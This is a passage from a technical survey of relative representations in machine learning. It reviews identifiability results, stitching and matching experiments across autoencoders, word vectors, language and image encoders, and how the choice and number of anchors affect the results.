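The invariance proof shows that rotating the embeddings leaves their relative representations unchanged, but the converse matters more for interpreting a score. Suppose every input, including the anchors themselves, has the same relative representation in two networks of equal width. The anchors' cosines with one another then agree, so $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top = \mathbf{B}\mathbf{B}^\top$. Two sets of vectors with the same dot products differ by an orthogonal matrix, so $\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A}Q$. For any input with normalized embeddings $x$ and $y$ in the two networks, $\mathbf{A}x = \mathbf{B}y = \mathbf{A}Qy$, and if the anchors span the space, $x = Qy$. An exact match on such anchors therefore establishes that the embeddings' directions are the same up to a rotation or reflection. An approximate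 match establishes less, especially when the anchors are nearly parallel, because a small difference in the relative representations can then correspond to a large one in the embeddings.

Gupta and colleagues prove a harder version for models such as CLIP, which embed images and captions in one space. Their anchors for images are texts, and their anchors for texts are images. If two models agree on all dot products with these anchors, and the anchors span the space, then a linear map $T$ carries one model's image embeddings to the other's. For models of equal width, $(T^{-1})^\top$ does the same for the text embeddings. Because all embeddings have length 1, $f^\top(T^\top T - I)f = 0$ for every image embedding $f$. If the matrices $ff^\top$ span the space of symmetric matrices, it follows that $T^\top T = I$, so $T$ is a rotation. In 512 dimensions, this requires at least 131,328 distinct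 image embeddings, but 512 anchors of each kind are still enough.

They also explain why two such models might agree. At the optimum of the contrastive loss, the score for an image and a caption equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. This holds even for models trained on different collections, as long as each collection filters images and texts independently from the same underlying distribution. Matching scores don't guarantee matching cosines, because each model divides its dot products by its own temperature and can add an offset. The optimal score may also be impossible to express as a dot product of unit vectors in a few hundred dimensions, so the agreement is approximate at best.

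Measurements on real models suggest that their embeddings are roughly related by a rotation. For each of three pairs of models, Gupta and colleagues fitted one orthogonal map between the centred image embeddings, using photographs of pets. The average cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same image rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the same map brought the text embeddings into much closer agreement. A cosine in that range corresponds to an angle of 26 to 37 degrees, so the rotation captures much of the relationship but is far from exact.

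These errors do not always affect retrieval. Gupta and colleagues show that retrieval still matches a mapped class prompt to its counterpart whenever the gap between classes, measured within the part of the space that the images determine, is more than twice the worst interference from the rest of the space. Two spaces can therefore differ substantially and still give perfect retrieval among a few well-separated classes.

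Most of these theorems apply to the final embedding, whose dot products enter the loss directly. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem. The theory has no comparable guarantee for a network cut in the middle, and for ReLU layers it explicitly allows stretches that change the cosines.

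## Stitching and matching experiments

The theorems don't establish whether the cosines of ordinary trained networks agree, so the case for relative representations rests mainly on experiments. Moschella and colleagues ran the original experiments, which range from easy cases where the networks differ only in their random seed to harder ones where they differ in architecture, width and training data.

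### Autoencoders from different seeds

The first test used autoencoders on four collections of small images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (photographs in 10 and 100 classes). For each collection, Moschella and colleagues trained the same network five times with different seeds, then joined encoders to decoders from other runs. They tested one version in which the decoder received the encoder's 500-number code directly, and another in which the network first converted the code to its cosines with 500 anchors, both during and after training.

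The table gives the mean squared error of the rebuilt images in thousandths, averaged over the four collections. Maiorca specifies this unit, which the original table leaves out.

| Network | Decoder's input | Own decoder | Decoder from another run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder | Absolute | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| Autoencoder | Relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Variational autoencoder | Absolute | 2.84 | 91.27 |
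| Variational autoencoder | Relative | 5.22 | 14.97 |

Switching decoders multiplies the plain autoencoder's error by about 64 with absolute codes and by about three with relative representations. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a stitched error of 100.56 means that a typical pixel is off by about 0.32, and an error of 8.16 means about 0.09. Moschella and colleagues describe the improvement as up to two orders of magnitude. Maiorca corrects this to between 5 and 35 times, depending on the network and the images, and the measured errors support this range.

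The first column of errors gives each autoencoder's error with its own decoder, before any stitching. The relative autoencoder's error is 76% higher than the absolute one's. Some increase is unsurprising, since the cosines discard length and random anchors may cover some directions of the space poorly.

The stitched results are also uneven. On MNIST the relative autoencoder's error rose from 1.18 to 2.83, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 3.50 to 18.03. The stitched CIFAR-100 error had a standard deviation of 12.46, so some combinations of runs must have worked much better than others.

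The training loss of a variational autoencoder includes a penalty that makes its codes resemble samples from a simple fixed distribution, so most points in its latent space decode to a plausible image. When Moschella and colleagues stitched these networks using absolute codes, the outputs looked realistic but showed the wrong thing. A realistic output is therefore poor evidence of a good match, and the error has to be measured against the original image.

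These autoencoders are a favourable case because they share an architecture and because the relative versions were trained with the cosines in place, so their training loss depended on the embeddings only through those cosines. Success here shows that networks built for the method can exchange parts after separate training, but not that two ordinary autoencoders would produce embeddings with matching angles. The experiments with pretrained encoders test that more directly.

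### What relative training costs a classifier

Classifiers seem to lose less than autoencoders from the conversion to relative representations. Moschella and colleagues trained comparable classifiers with and without the conversion, and did no stitching in this comparison. They scored the classifiers from 0 to 100 by weighted F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results in proportion to class size.

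On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the relative classifiers scored within 0.15 points of the absolute ones. On three citation networks, where the task is to assign each publication to a topic, the gap was at most one point. The gap was larger on CIFAR-100, where absolute representations scored 68.88 and relative ones 66.72, a difference several times the spread between seeds. CIFAR-100 has by far the most classes of the seven datasets, so a classifier may need finer distinctions than the cosines preserve, but one dataset isn't enough to establish this.

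### Two sets of word vectors

Word2Vec and FastText each assign a fixed vector to every word, based on the words that usually appear near it. FastText also uses pieces of words. Moschella and colleagues took versions that other researchers had trained on different text and kept about 20,000 words that appear in both. They chose 300 of these words at random as anchors, to match the dimension of the original vectors, and repeated the comparison with ten random seeds.

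Matching words by absolute coordinates gave a mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of 0.00. With relative representations, MRR was 0.94 from FastText to Word2Vec and 0.98 in the other direction. Random ranking among 20,000 words would give about 0.0005. An MRR of 0.94 implies that at least 88% of words had their own counterpart as the nearest neighbour, and 0.98 implies at least 96%. This is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the autoencoder results, because no decoder was involved and neither model had been trained for use with relative representations.

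The neighbourhoods agree less well. The average Jaccard similarity between the sets of ten nearest neighbours was 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. These averages correspond to a typical overlap of five or six words out of ten, and could arise even if no two neighbourhoods matched exactly.

Retrieval can be near-perfect even when only half of a word's neighbours are shared. The word's ninth and fifteenth neighbours may be almost equally close, so a slight distortion can swap them and lower the overlap without affecting the nearest match.

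Moschella and colleagues attribute the missing overlap to semantic differences between the two models. That is plausible for models trained on different text, but the experiment can't separate such differences from noise. Training one model twice on the same text would have provided a baseline. The conversion itself also changes the neighbourhoods. Maiorca reports that word similarities before and after conversion correlate at 0.79 for FastText and 0.78 for Word2Vec, so each model loses some of its original structure before the two are compared.

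### One classifier, four languages

Moschella and colleagues next joined encoders for different languages to one classifier. The encoders were four pretrained transformers (the architecture behind current language models), one each for English, Spanish, French and Japanese. All were variants of RoBERTa, and each represented a review as a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers trained the classifier to tell positive English reviews from negative ones, then gave it relative representations of Spanish, French or Japanese reviews from the corresponding encoder.

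The anchors were either translated reviews or Wikipedia sentences drawn at random from the 3,338 available in all four languages. The scores are weighted F1, averaged over five seeds. The last column gives each encoder's score with a classifier trained on its own language, using relative representations and translated anchors.

| Encoder | English classifier, absolute | English classifier, translated anchors | English classifier, Wikipedia anchors | Own-language classifier |
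| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 91.5 | 90.1 | 90.5 | 90.1 |
| Spanish | 43.7 | 82.8 | 78.5 | 90.0 |
| French | 54.4 | 78.5 | 70.4 | 85.7 |
| Japanese | 48.7 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 81.0 |

If the two classes are equally common, guessing scores about 50 and giving the same answer every time scores about 33. The results with absolute representations are in that region, ranging from 33.2 to 66.5 across all language pairs. The high value is probably luck, because a two-class classifier depends largely on one direction in the latent space, which can line up by chance with a useful direction in an unrelated space.

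Relative representations do much better than that, but the loss is still considerable. The Japanese result looks worst partly because the Japanese encoder is weaker to begin with. Replacing each encoder's own-language classifier with the English one lowers the score by about 7 points for Spanish and French and 15 for Japanese.

The other classifiers follow a similar pattern. With translated anchors, the six stitched combinations of English, Spanish and French average 80.7, and the six that involve Japanese average 69.7. With Wikipedia anchors, the averages are 75.6 and 63.9. Wikipedia sentences can therefore connect classifiers of product reviews, though the averages are 5 to 6 points lower than with translated reviews.

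Predicting the exact number of stars, from one to five, is harder. Guessing would score about 20. With translated anchors, the English classifier scored 61.2 on English, 51.7 on Spanish, 49.2 on French and 37.3 on Japanese.

### Different encoders for English text

Moschella and colleagues then kept the language fixed and varied the encoder. They used two versions of BERT (one distinguishes capital letters and the other doesn't), RoBERTa (BERT with a retuned training procedure) and ELECTRA (trained with a different objective). All four represent a text as 768 numbers. The tasks were to sort questions by type (TREC), encyclopedia entries by category (DBpedia) and Amazon reviews by rating. The table shows average weighted F1.

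| Task | Classes | Absolute, own decoder | Absolute, stitched | Relative, own decoder | Relative, stitched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TREC | 6 | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
| Amazon, two ratings | 2 | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Amazon, five ratings | 5 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

The DBpedia average is misleading by itself because its standard deviation is 21.1. Scores can't exceed 100, so with a spread that wide, at least one result must be below about 63. Some combinations probably transferred almost perfectly while others did badly, and the average doesn't show which. Anyone planning to join two particular encoders would need the result for that pair.

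On the five-rating task, converting to relative representations lowers the score by 6 points, and stitching lowers it by another 16. Stitching reduces the margin over random guessing from about 29 points, for an encoder with its own relative decoder, to about 13.

### Different image encoders

The hardest tests used four image encoders. Three are vision transformers (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and process them with a transformer. These are ViT-small (384 dimensions), ViT-base (768 dimensions) and a hybrid (768 dimensions) that first passes the image through a convolutional network. The fourth, RexNet (1,280 dimensions), is purely convolutional, so it scans images with small learned filters. All four had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and Moschella and colleagues left them frozen. ViT-base had also been trained on a much larger collection.

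They trained classifiers on three sets of labels: CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories, its 100 narrow ones and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The table shows the classifiers' average weighted F1 scores. The first two columns of scores cover all four encoders, and the stitched columns include both directions for each pair.

| Labels | Own decoder, absolute | Own decoder, relative | Stitched, two ViTs | Stitched, ViT and RexNet |
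| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 20 classes | 89.2 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 82.9 | 81.7 | 70.8 | 50.7 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 78.7 | 77.4 | 52.0 | 40.9 |

Converting to relative representations lowers the score by only about 1 point on each task, so almost all of the loss comes from switching encoders. Pairs that include RexNet lose far more than pairs of ViTs, which fits the expectation that less similar networks have less similar angles. However, RexNet differs from the ViTs in both architecture and width, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. The absolute method can't join encoders of different widths. Between the two 768-dimensional ViTs, it scored 6.2 and 4.7 on the 20-class task, where guessing would score about 5.

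The two CIFAR-100 rows use the same images and encoders and differ only in their labels. The average over all stitched pairs is 13 points below the unstitched average with 20 labels and 21 points below it with 100. A stitching score therefore depends on the labels as well as the two latent spaces.

The score also depends on which network supplies the encoder and which supplies the decoder. On the 20-class task, a ViT-base decoder scored 76.8 with RexNet's encoder, but a RexNet decoder scored only 55.0 with ViT-base's encoder. Moschella and colleagues suggest that the RexNet decoder scored low because there were too few anchors, since RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors. Maiorca notes that the RexNet decoder has the biggest drop only on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the weakest combination was RexNet's encoder with ViT-base's decoder, at 30.8.

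Moschella and colleagues also matched individual images between ViT-base and ViT-small, using 500 anchors and about 20,000 images from CIFAR-10. The average cosine between the two relative representations of an image was 0.97, compared with 0.86 for the word vectors, but retrieval was much worse, with an MRR of 0.27 in one direction and 0.30 in the other. Neighbourhood overlap was 0.11, or about two shared neighbours out of ten.

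Clustered anchors can produce this pattern, because they raise the cosine for mismatched images too. An MRR of 0.27 is still far above the 0.004 or so expected if the two encoders agreed only on an image's class and ranked the roughly 2,000 images in that class at random. So the two ViTs share a good deal of detail about individual images, but much less than the word models share about words.

### Later repetitions

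In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) re-ran the original method with random anchors and cosine similarity as a baseline for their modification. They used the same four image encoders and CIFAR-100's 20 broad categories. This replication isn't fully independent, because one of the advisers, Fabian Mager, has published with Maiorca.

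Svendsen and colleagues' results agree well with the original. Their twelve stitched combinations average 72.1, compared with 74.5 in the original, and their unstitched relative classifiers average 86.4, compared with 87.9. The small differences may be due to the number of anchors. Svendsen and colleagues used 300, whereas the original must have used at least 768 if RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than anchors.

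The original results and those of Svendsen and colleagues disagree about RexNet. In the original results, decoders trained on RexNet score between 53 and 60. Svendsen and colleagues report scores between 53 and 57 for the opposite arrangement, RexNet's encoder with ViT decoders. Swapping the encoder and decoder labels in either table would bring the two into close agreement, so one of them is probably mislabelled. Both tables show a difference of roughly 15 to 25 points between the two directions, but it is unclear which direction scores lower.

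They also repeated the cross-language experiment with BERT-type encoders for English, German, French, Spanish and Chinese, again classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. Classifiers paired with their own encoders averaged 88.4, and the twenty stitched combinations averaged 74.3, ranging from 67.4 to 81.2. The choice of anchors and other random factors mattered a good deal, since the standard deviation over six seeds reached 7.9 for one pair.

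In these results, transfer does not always get worse as languages become more distant. Averaged over both directions, transfer between English and Chinese scored 76.4, compared with 73.3 between English and German. Japanese was the hardest language in the original experiment, but that may be due more to the particular Japanese encoder than to the language.

*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) gives baseline accuracies for stitching more recent pretrained vision models with cosine relative representations. The averages across a group of models are 0.91 on CIFAR-10, 0.78 on CIFAR-100, 0.55 on ImageNet, 0.53 on CUB (a collection of bird species) and 0.38 on SVHN (digits from photographs of house numbers). These averages may include encoders paired with their own decoders, which would inflate them somewhat.

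CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have ten classes, so the number of classes can't explain the gap between them. General-purpose encoders may separate animals and vehicles much better than digits in street scenes, in which case a decoder would do poorly on SVHN even without stitching. The encoders may also differ more in how they represent features that were unimportant in their training.

Absolute coordinates don't transfer between newer text encoders either. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) describes a search test with seven public text embedding models, in which one model embedded the queries and another embedded the documents. Without alignment, retrieval across models failed almost completely. That test didn't evaluate relative representations. Svendsen and colleagues did evaluate them on small language models, where matching sentences with random anchors and cosine similarity mostly failed.

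### What a stitched score measures

A simple calculation shows what a classifier needs from a foreign encoder. Suppose network B's decoder gives class $c$ the score $w_c^\top r + b_c$ for a relative representation $r$. On B's own representation of an input, the winning class $c$ beats another class $c'$ by the margin

$$m_{c'} = (w_c - w_{c'})^\top r^B_x + b_c - b_{c'}.$$

Replacing $r^B_x$ with network A's representation $r^A_x$ changes this margin by $(w_c - w_{c'})^\top(r^A_x - r^B_x)$. The label is certain to stay the same if, for every other class $c'$,

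$$\lVert r^A_x - r^B_x\rVert < \frac{m_{c'}}{\lVert w_c - w_{c'}\rVert}.$$

A classifier's prediction stays the same when the difference between two encoders' representations is small compared with the distance to the nearest class boundary. Dividing the same images into more classes tends to bring those boundaries closer, which would explain why the same encoders lose more performance with 100 labels than with 20. An autoencoder has no such margin, because any difference in the decoder's input can change the pixels.

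A high stitched accuracy therefore establishes that the two encoders place the classes in roughly the same arrangement relative to the anchors. It says little about the arrangement within each class. If two networks agreed perfectly about where cats and lorries go but ordered the individual cats in unrelated ways, a stitched classifier could still be perfect. Svendsen and colleagues' results for ViT-small and ViT-base come surprisingly close to this situation. Stitched classifiers scored 75.3 and 82.3 on 20 categories, while the MRR for matching individual images was only 0.016. (That MRR isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.27, since the images and the number of anchors differ.)

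A low stitched score is harder to interpret, because encoders that hold the same information can still differ in their cosines. Moschella and colleagues showed this in a comparison using XLM-R, a single network trained on many languages. Its coordinates are already shared across languages, so a decoder trained on one language works on another without conversion.

On the five-rating review task, a decoder trained on XLM-R's Japanese embeddings scored 61.4 on Japanese and 59.5 on English with absolute coordinates, but 57.7 on Japanese and only 39.5 on English with relative representations. The absolute result shows that the English embeddings held the necessary information in a form the Japanese decoder could use. Converting the embeddings to cosine similarities with parallel anchors lost much of that agreement, so the relative score alone would greatly understate how similar the two sets of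 embeddings were.

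## Experiments that vary the anchors

The anchors partly determine how much agreement the conversion to cosines loses. A researcher can change the number of anchors, the method for picking them and the data they come from without changing the networks or the similarity function.

### How many anchors

With a single anchor, the relative representation is one number, and all inputs at the same angle from the anchor get the same representation. Repeating that anchor 300 times only repeats the number. Moschella and colleagues mention both as cases of collapse, and report two small experiments on the number of anchors. In the first, they classified CIFAR-100 images into the dataset's 20 broad categories using relative representations from a frozen vision transformer, and accuracy rose steadily with the number of anchors. In the second, they trained a graph network end to end to sort the publications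 in Cora (a citation network) by topic, with the conversion to relative representations built into the network. In that experiment, adding anchors sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

With a frozen encoder, adding an anchor only gives the classifier one more input feature, which it can give little weight. In end-to-end training, each weight update also moves the anchors' representations, so the meaning of the decoder's inputs keeps changing. Moschella and colleagues offer this explanation, and add that graphs are a less stable domain than images. The two experiments differ in data, architecture and training, so comparing them can't separate these causes. The plot for Cora also leaves out some collapsed runs, which makes training look more stable than it was.

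*Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* reports stitching results on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. With cosine similarity, the average accuracy was 0.425 with 200 random anchors, 0.531 with 500 and 0.559 with 1,000. Coverage of the classes may explain why the gains shrink. CUB has 200 species, and if they are equally common, 200 random anchors leave about 37% of them without an anchor, 500 leave 8% and 1,000 leave less than 1%. A species doesn't strictly need its own anchor, though, since similarities to other birds also help to locate it. Moschella and colleagues recommend sampling anchors from every class when the task is classification.

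Matching can need far fewer anchors than the latent space has dimensions. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* also tests autoencoders with 128-dimensional codes, replacing cosine similarity with a distance measured through the decoder. MRR was 0.35 with 5 anchors, 0.84 with 10 and 0.99 with 25, and it barely changed from 50 anchors to 500. If the codes lie near a low-dimensional surface, a few well-measured similarities are enough to tell them apart. With cosine similarity, the same autoencoders needed more anchors, and their scores varied more between random sets of anchors. The choice of similarity function still matters when there are many anchors. *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023) stitches two vision transformers on CIFAR-100 using 10 to 800 anchors, and a combination of several similarity functions performs best throughout that range.

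Moschella and colleagues blamed a shortage of anchors for the poor results of decoders trained on RexNet, which had more dimensions (1,280) than anchors. But the shortage seems to have little effect on RexNet's own classifier. Converting to relative representations lowered its score from 82.1 to 80.2 on the 20 CIFAR-100 categories, and from 73.8 to 72.6 on ImageNet. ViT-base, which had enough anchors, dropped further on ImageNet, by 2.1 points.

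The repetition by Svendsen and colleagues is stronger evidence against this explanation. They used 300 anchors, fewer than the dimensions of any of the four encoders. If a shortage of anchors lowered scores that much, pairs of ViTs should have scored much lower too. Their average fell only from 82.4 in the original to 79.5, and the average for pairs that include RexNet fell from 66.7 to 64.8. The gap between the two groups hardly changed, so it probably comes mostly from differences between RexNet and the ViTs.

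Adding anchors can also reduce accuracy when a researcher converts relative representations back into a network's native coordinates. Hüttebräucker, Fiorellino and colleagues (2024) did this in *Relative Representations of Latent Spaces enable Efficient Semantic Channel Equalization* to connect image encoders to existing classifiers. Accuracy generally rose with the number of anchors, but when they used a pseudoinverse for the conversion, it fell once there were many. They attribute this to the growing size of the matrix to invert, but that can't be quite right, because the matrix in their formula, $\mathbf{B}^\top\mathbf{B}$, has one row per latent dimension however many anchors there are. A likelier cause is that, as the number of anchors approaches the number of dimensions, the newest anchors are almost combinations of the earlier ones, and the inversion amplifies small errors. Their alternative,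 a gradient search for the embedding whose relative representation best matches the one received, kept its accuracy better.

### Why redundant anchors add little

Suppose a new anchor $a_k$ is nearly a combination of the anchors already in the set:

$$a_k = \sum_{i<k} c_i a_i + \varepsilon n,$$

where $n$ is a unit vector perpendicular to all the earlier anchors. For an input with unit-length embedding $x$, the new entry of the relative representation is

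$$r_k = \sum_{i<k} c_i r_i + \varepsilon\, n^\top x.$$

The sum is predictable from the earlier entries. Only the last term is new, and it is never larger than $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and the two networks' cosines typically differ by 0.05, the differences between the networks obscure the new information. Once the anchors span the space, $\varepsilon$ is zero for every further anchor. Extra anchors can still average out some of the noise, but they add no new information about the embedding.

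Redundant anchors also distort comparisons. With anchors at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, two perpendicular inputs at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ have perpendicular relative representations. If the first anchor appears twice, the representations become $(0.6, 0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.8, -0.6)$, and the cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.32. A trained classifier can compensate by giving the repeated entries less weight. Nearest-neighbour retrieval has no weights to adjust, so the choice of anchors should matter more for retrieval than for stitched classifiers.

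### Which inputs to choose

Moschella and colleagues compared four ways of choosing anchors, using the two sets of word vectors and the two ViTs from their matching experiments:

- Uniform sampling picks inputs at random.
- Farthest-point sampling adds one anchor at a time, always taking the input farthest from the anchors chosen so far.
- The k-means method divides the embeddings into as many clusters as there are anchors, and takes the input nearest the centre of each cluster.
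- The frequency method, for words only, uses the most common words after skipping the first 400, which are mostly words like "the" and "of".

For the frequency method, the researchers probably drew 300 anchors from each of three pools, the top 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 words, because the scores vary between random seeds. The description of the method, however, reads as if every word in a pool served as an anchor.

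Each cell in the table gives the scores for both directions, FastText to Word2Vec and the reverse for words, and ViT-base to ViT-small and the reverse for images.

| Anchors | Words, MRR | Words, neighbour overlap | Words, cosine | Images, MRR | Images, cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.27, 0.30 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| Farthest-point | 0.94, 0.98 | 0.34, 0.41 | 0.81, 0.83 | 0.37, 0.39 | 0.96, 0.96 |
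| k-means | 0.94, 0.97 | 0.35, 0.39 | 0.87, 0.87 | 0.25, 0.27 | 0.97, 0.97 |
| Top 1,000 words | 0.84, 0.97 | 0.27, 0.35 | 0.85, 0.85 | – | – |
| Top 5,000 words | 0.92, 0.97 | 0.32, 0.38 | 0.86, 0.86 | – | – |
| Top 10,000 words | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.86, 0.86 | – | – |

For words, the first three methods are nearly tied. Moschella and colleagues write that farthest-point sampling has the best neighbour overlap everywhere, but k-means beats it by 0.01 in one direction, which is within the noise. Anchors drawn from the 1,000 most common words do worse, and the scores recover as the pool widens. This fits the idea that anchors should cover the space, if common words occupy only part of it.

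The effect is clearer on images, where farthest-point sampling raises MRR by about 0.1 in both directions, roughly ten times the standard deviation between seeds. Moschella and colleagues suggest that k-means does worse because it favours dense regions. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so 500 random images include about 50 from each, and many of these anchors must be nearly redundant.

The methods' ranking by average cosine is almost the reverse of their ranking by retrieval. Farthest-point sampling has the lowest average cosine between the two networks' lists but is the best at retrieving the right image. Crowded anchors inflate the cosine, and spreading them out removes some of that inflation. Choosing anchors to maximise the average cosine would therefore have led to worse retrieval.

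Farthest-point sampling and k-means depend on distances in a particular network, and two inputs that are far apart in one network may be close in another. The later study of geodesic representations, which compares several vision models at once, selects anchors in each model, pools them and then randomly thins the pool to the desired size. This thinning may undo some of the spacing. The study reports results pair by pair for both methods but does not conclude whether either one beats uniform sampling. Moschella and colleagues kept uniform sampling for their main experiments because it needs no extra computation and performs well enough.

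### Anchors from outside the task's data

One experiment linked product-review classifiers across languages using anchors from outside the task's domain, namely Wikipedia sentences. Using these instead of translated reviews lowered the average stitched score from 75.2 to 69.8 on the two-class task and from 42.5 to 39.4 on the five-rating task. Classifiers paired with their own encoders scored about the same with either set of anchors, averaging 86.7 with translated reviews and 86.8 with Wikipedia sentences on the two-class task, and 55.9 and 56.5 on the five-rating task.

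Wikipedia anchors therefore preserve as much of the information a classifier needs from a review as review anchors do. The loss appears only when the encoder and classifier come from different languages. Perhaps the angle between a review and a Wikipedia sentence differs more between encoders than the angle between two reviews does. The quality of the pairs could also be responsible, because the reviews were machine translations and the Wikipedia sentences came from an automatically matched corpus. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

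Moschella and colleagues state that the encoder must be able to compute a meaningful embedding of the anchor that is comparable with its embeddings of the task's inputs. Their language encoders had learned from varied text in their own language, so encyclopedia sentences were not unusual inputs. Their image encoders had never trained on CIFAR-100 but could still handle its photographs. An encoder trained only on handwritten digits would be poorly suited to anchors that show birds. It would still produce embeddings for them, but its training would not have taught it to arrange birds consistently, so a second digit encoder could arrange them quite differently.

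### Finding more anchors from a few known pairs

Sometimes a researcher has only a few known anchor pairs. In *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations*, Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues (2023) start with 15, which they call seeds, and expand them to 300. They pick 285 more anchors at random in network A and search for their counterparts in network B.

Let $\mathbf{A}$ hold A's 300 anchors as unit-length rows, and let $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ hold the current guesses for B's. In the notation used here, with $k = 300$, the objective is

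$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{B}}}\ \sum_y \frac1k \big\lVert \mathbf{A}\,\pi(y) - \tilde{\mathbf{B}}\,y \big\rVert^2,$$

where every row of $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ has length 1, $y$ runs over B's embeddings, and $\pi(y)$ is the embedding in A that currently seems to match $y$. The procedure is as follows.

1. Fill 15 rows of $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ with the seeds' embeddings and the other 285 with random vectors.
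2. Compute relative representations in A with $\mathbf{A}$ and in B with $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$.
3. Match the two sets of lists with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which looks for a pairing with a low total cost.
4. Adjust $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ to reduce the squared difference between matched lists, keeping its rows at length 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for 250 rounds in the retrieval tests and 125 in the stitching test.
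6. Replace each row of $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$ with the nearest real embedding in B.

If B's space is an exact rotation of A's, the objective is zero with the correct anchors and matching. The procedure needs the seeds because there is little other information for computing the first matching.

For the word vectors and images, Cannistraci and colleagues shuffled one space to hide the true pairs. They also tested transfer between English and Spanish on the five-rating review task, where the two sets of reviews have no known pairing. The table compares the bootstrapped anchors with the seeds alone and with 300 known pairs.

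| Test | Score | 15 seeds | Bootstrapped to 300 | 300 known pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FastText to Word2Vec | MRR | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Word2Vec to FastText | MRR | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ViT-base to ViT-small | MRR | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| ViT-small to ViT-base | MRR | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Spanish encoder, English classifier | F1 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| English encoder, Spanish classifier | F1 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

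On words, the bootstrapped anchors do better than the true pairs. Neighbour overlap also rises, from 0.34 and 0.39 with true pairs to 0.52 and 0.50. The objective explains these gains. The procedure uses least squares over all 20,000 words to fit $\tilde{\mathbf{B}}$, a matrix that turns B's embeddings into A's relative representations. The method therefore needs fewer known pairs, but it brings back the fitted map and trains it on inferred pairs. The retrieval test then uses the same words. A score of 0.99 shows that the procedure recovered the correspondence, which is impressive from 15 pairs, but it isn't comparable with the 0.94 from true pairs as a measure of how similar the two spaces were originally.

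The other tests are less successful. In the review test, bootstrapping closes a little over half of the performance gap between using 15 and 300 known pairs. In the image test, it performs almost as well as the known pairs, but even those give poor retrieval. The two ViTs probably arrange images within a class too differently for any set of real anchors to match them reliably. Cannistraci and colleagues say it is a limitation that the method still needs seeds. They test only one number of seeds, so it's unclear how few would be enough.

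The average cosine is again misleading. From FastText to Word2Vec, it was 0.85 with only the 15 seeds and 0.86 with 300 known pairs, while MRR rose from 0.11 to 0.94.

### Averaged anchors

Hüttebräucker and colleagues build each anchor, which they call a prototype, from several inputs. They run k-means on one network's embeddings, with one cluster per anchor, then draw five inputs at random from each cluster and average their embeddings. For the matching anchor, they average the second network's embeddings of the same five inputs. They could not use the cluster centre itself for both networks, because it is a point in the first network's coordinates, not an input that the second network can encode.

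Svendsen and colleagues, who learn anchors as weighted mixtures of inputs, argue that averaging should make anchors more consistent between networks. If each network displaces each input by independent random noise, averaging $M$ inputs reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so five inputs cut it by about 55%. This reduction depends on the noise being independent, because if one network moves a whole cluster in the same direction, the average moves with it.

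The cosine with an averaged anchor is closely related to the cosines with its members. If the members $e_1, \dots, e_M$ have length 1 and their average is $\bar e$, then

$$\cos(x, \bar e) = \frac{1}{M\lVert\bar e\rVert}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\cos(x, e_j).$$

This is the average of the individual cosines, multiplied by a constant that is the same for every input. A prototype therefore adds no information beyond what its five members would provide as separate anchors. It combines some of that information into one less noisy number, which is useful to Hüttebräucker and colleagues because they want to send relative representations over a communication channel, where every entry takes up capacity.

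They tested the prototypes on Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, with encoders pretrained on ImageNet. Prototypes gave higher accuracy than the same number of random single images in almost all experiments. The paper plots the gains as curves but gives no average improvement. The comparison favours prototypes in one respect, because 300 prototypes require 1,500 shared images rather than 300. A fairer test for someone short of paired data would hold the number of shared images constant.

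The prototypes combine clustering with averaging, and the experiments don't test either separately. In Moschella and colleagues' image test, using single images near k-means centres as anchors gave slightly worse retrieval than using random images, so the gain more likely comes from averaging. However, that test measured how well individual images were matched, and anchors that blur the differences within a cluster could help a classifier while making individual images harder to tell apart.

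## Experiments that vary the similarity function

The similarity function determines which differences between two latent spaces a relative representation ignores, so choosing one means guessing how the spaces differ. Using cosine similarity means assuming that they differ by a rotation about the origin and a change of scale. If they differ in a way that alters cosines, better anchors can't help. Later researchers tried other assumptions, the more ambitious of which require more than anchors.

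| Similarity function | Changes to a space that leave the list the same | Needs besides anchors |
| --- | --- | --- |
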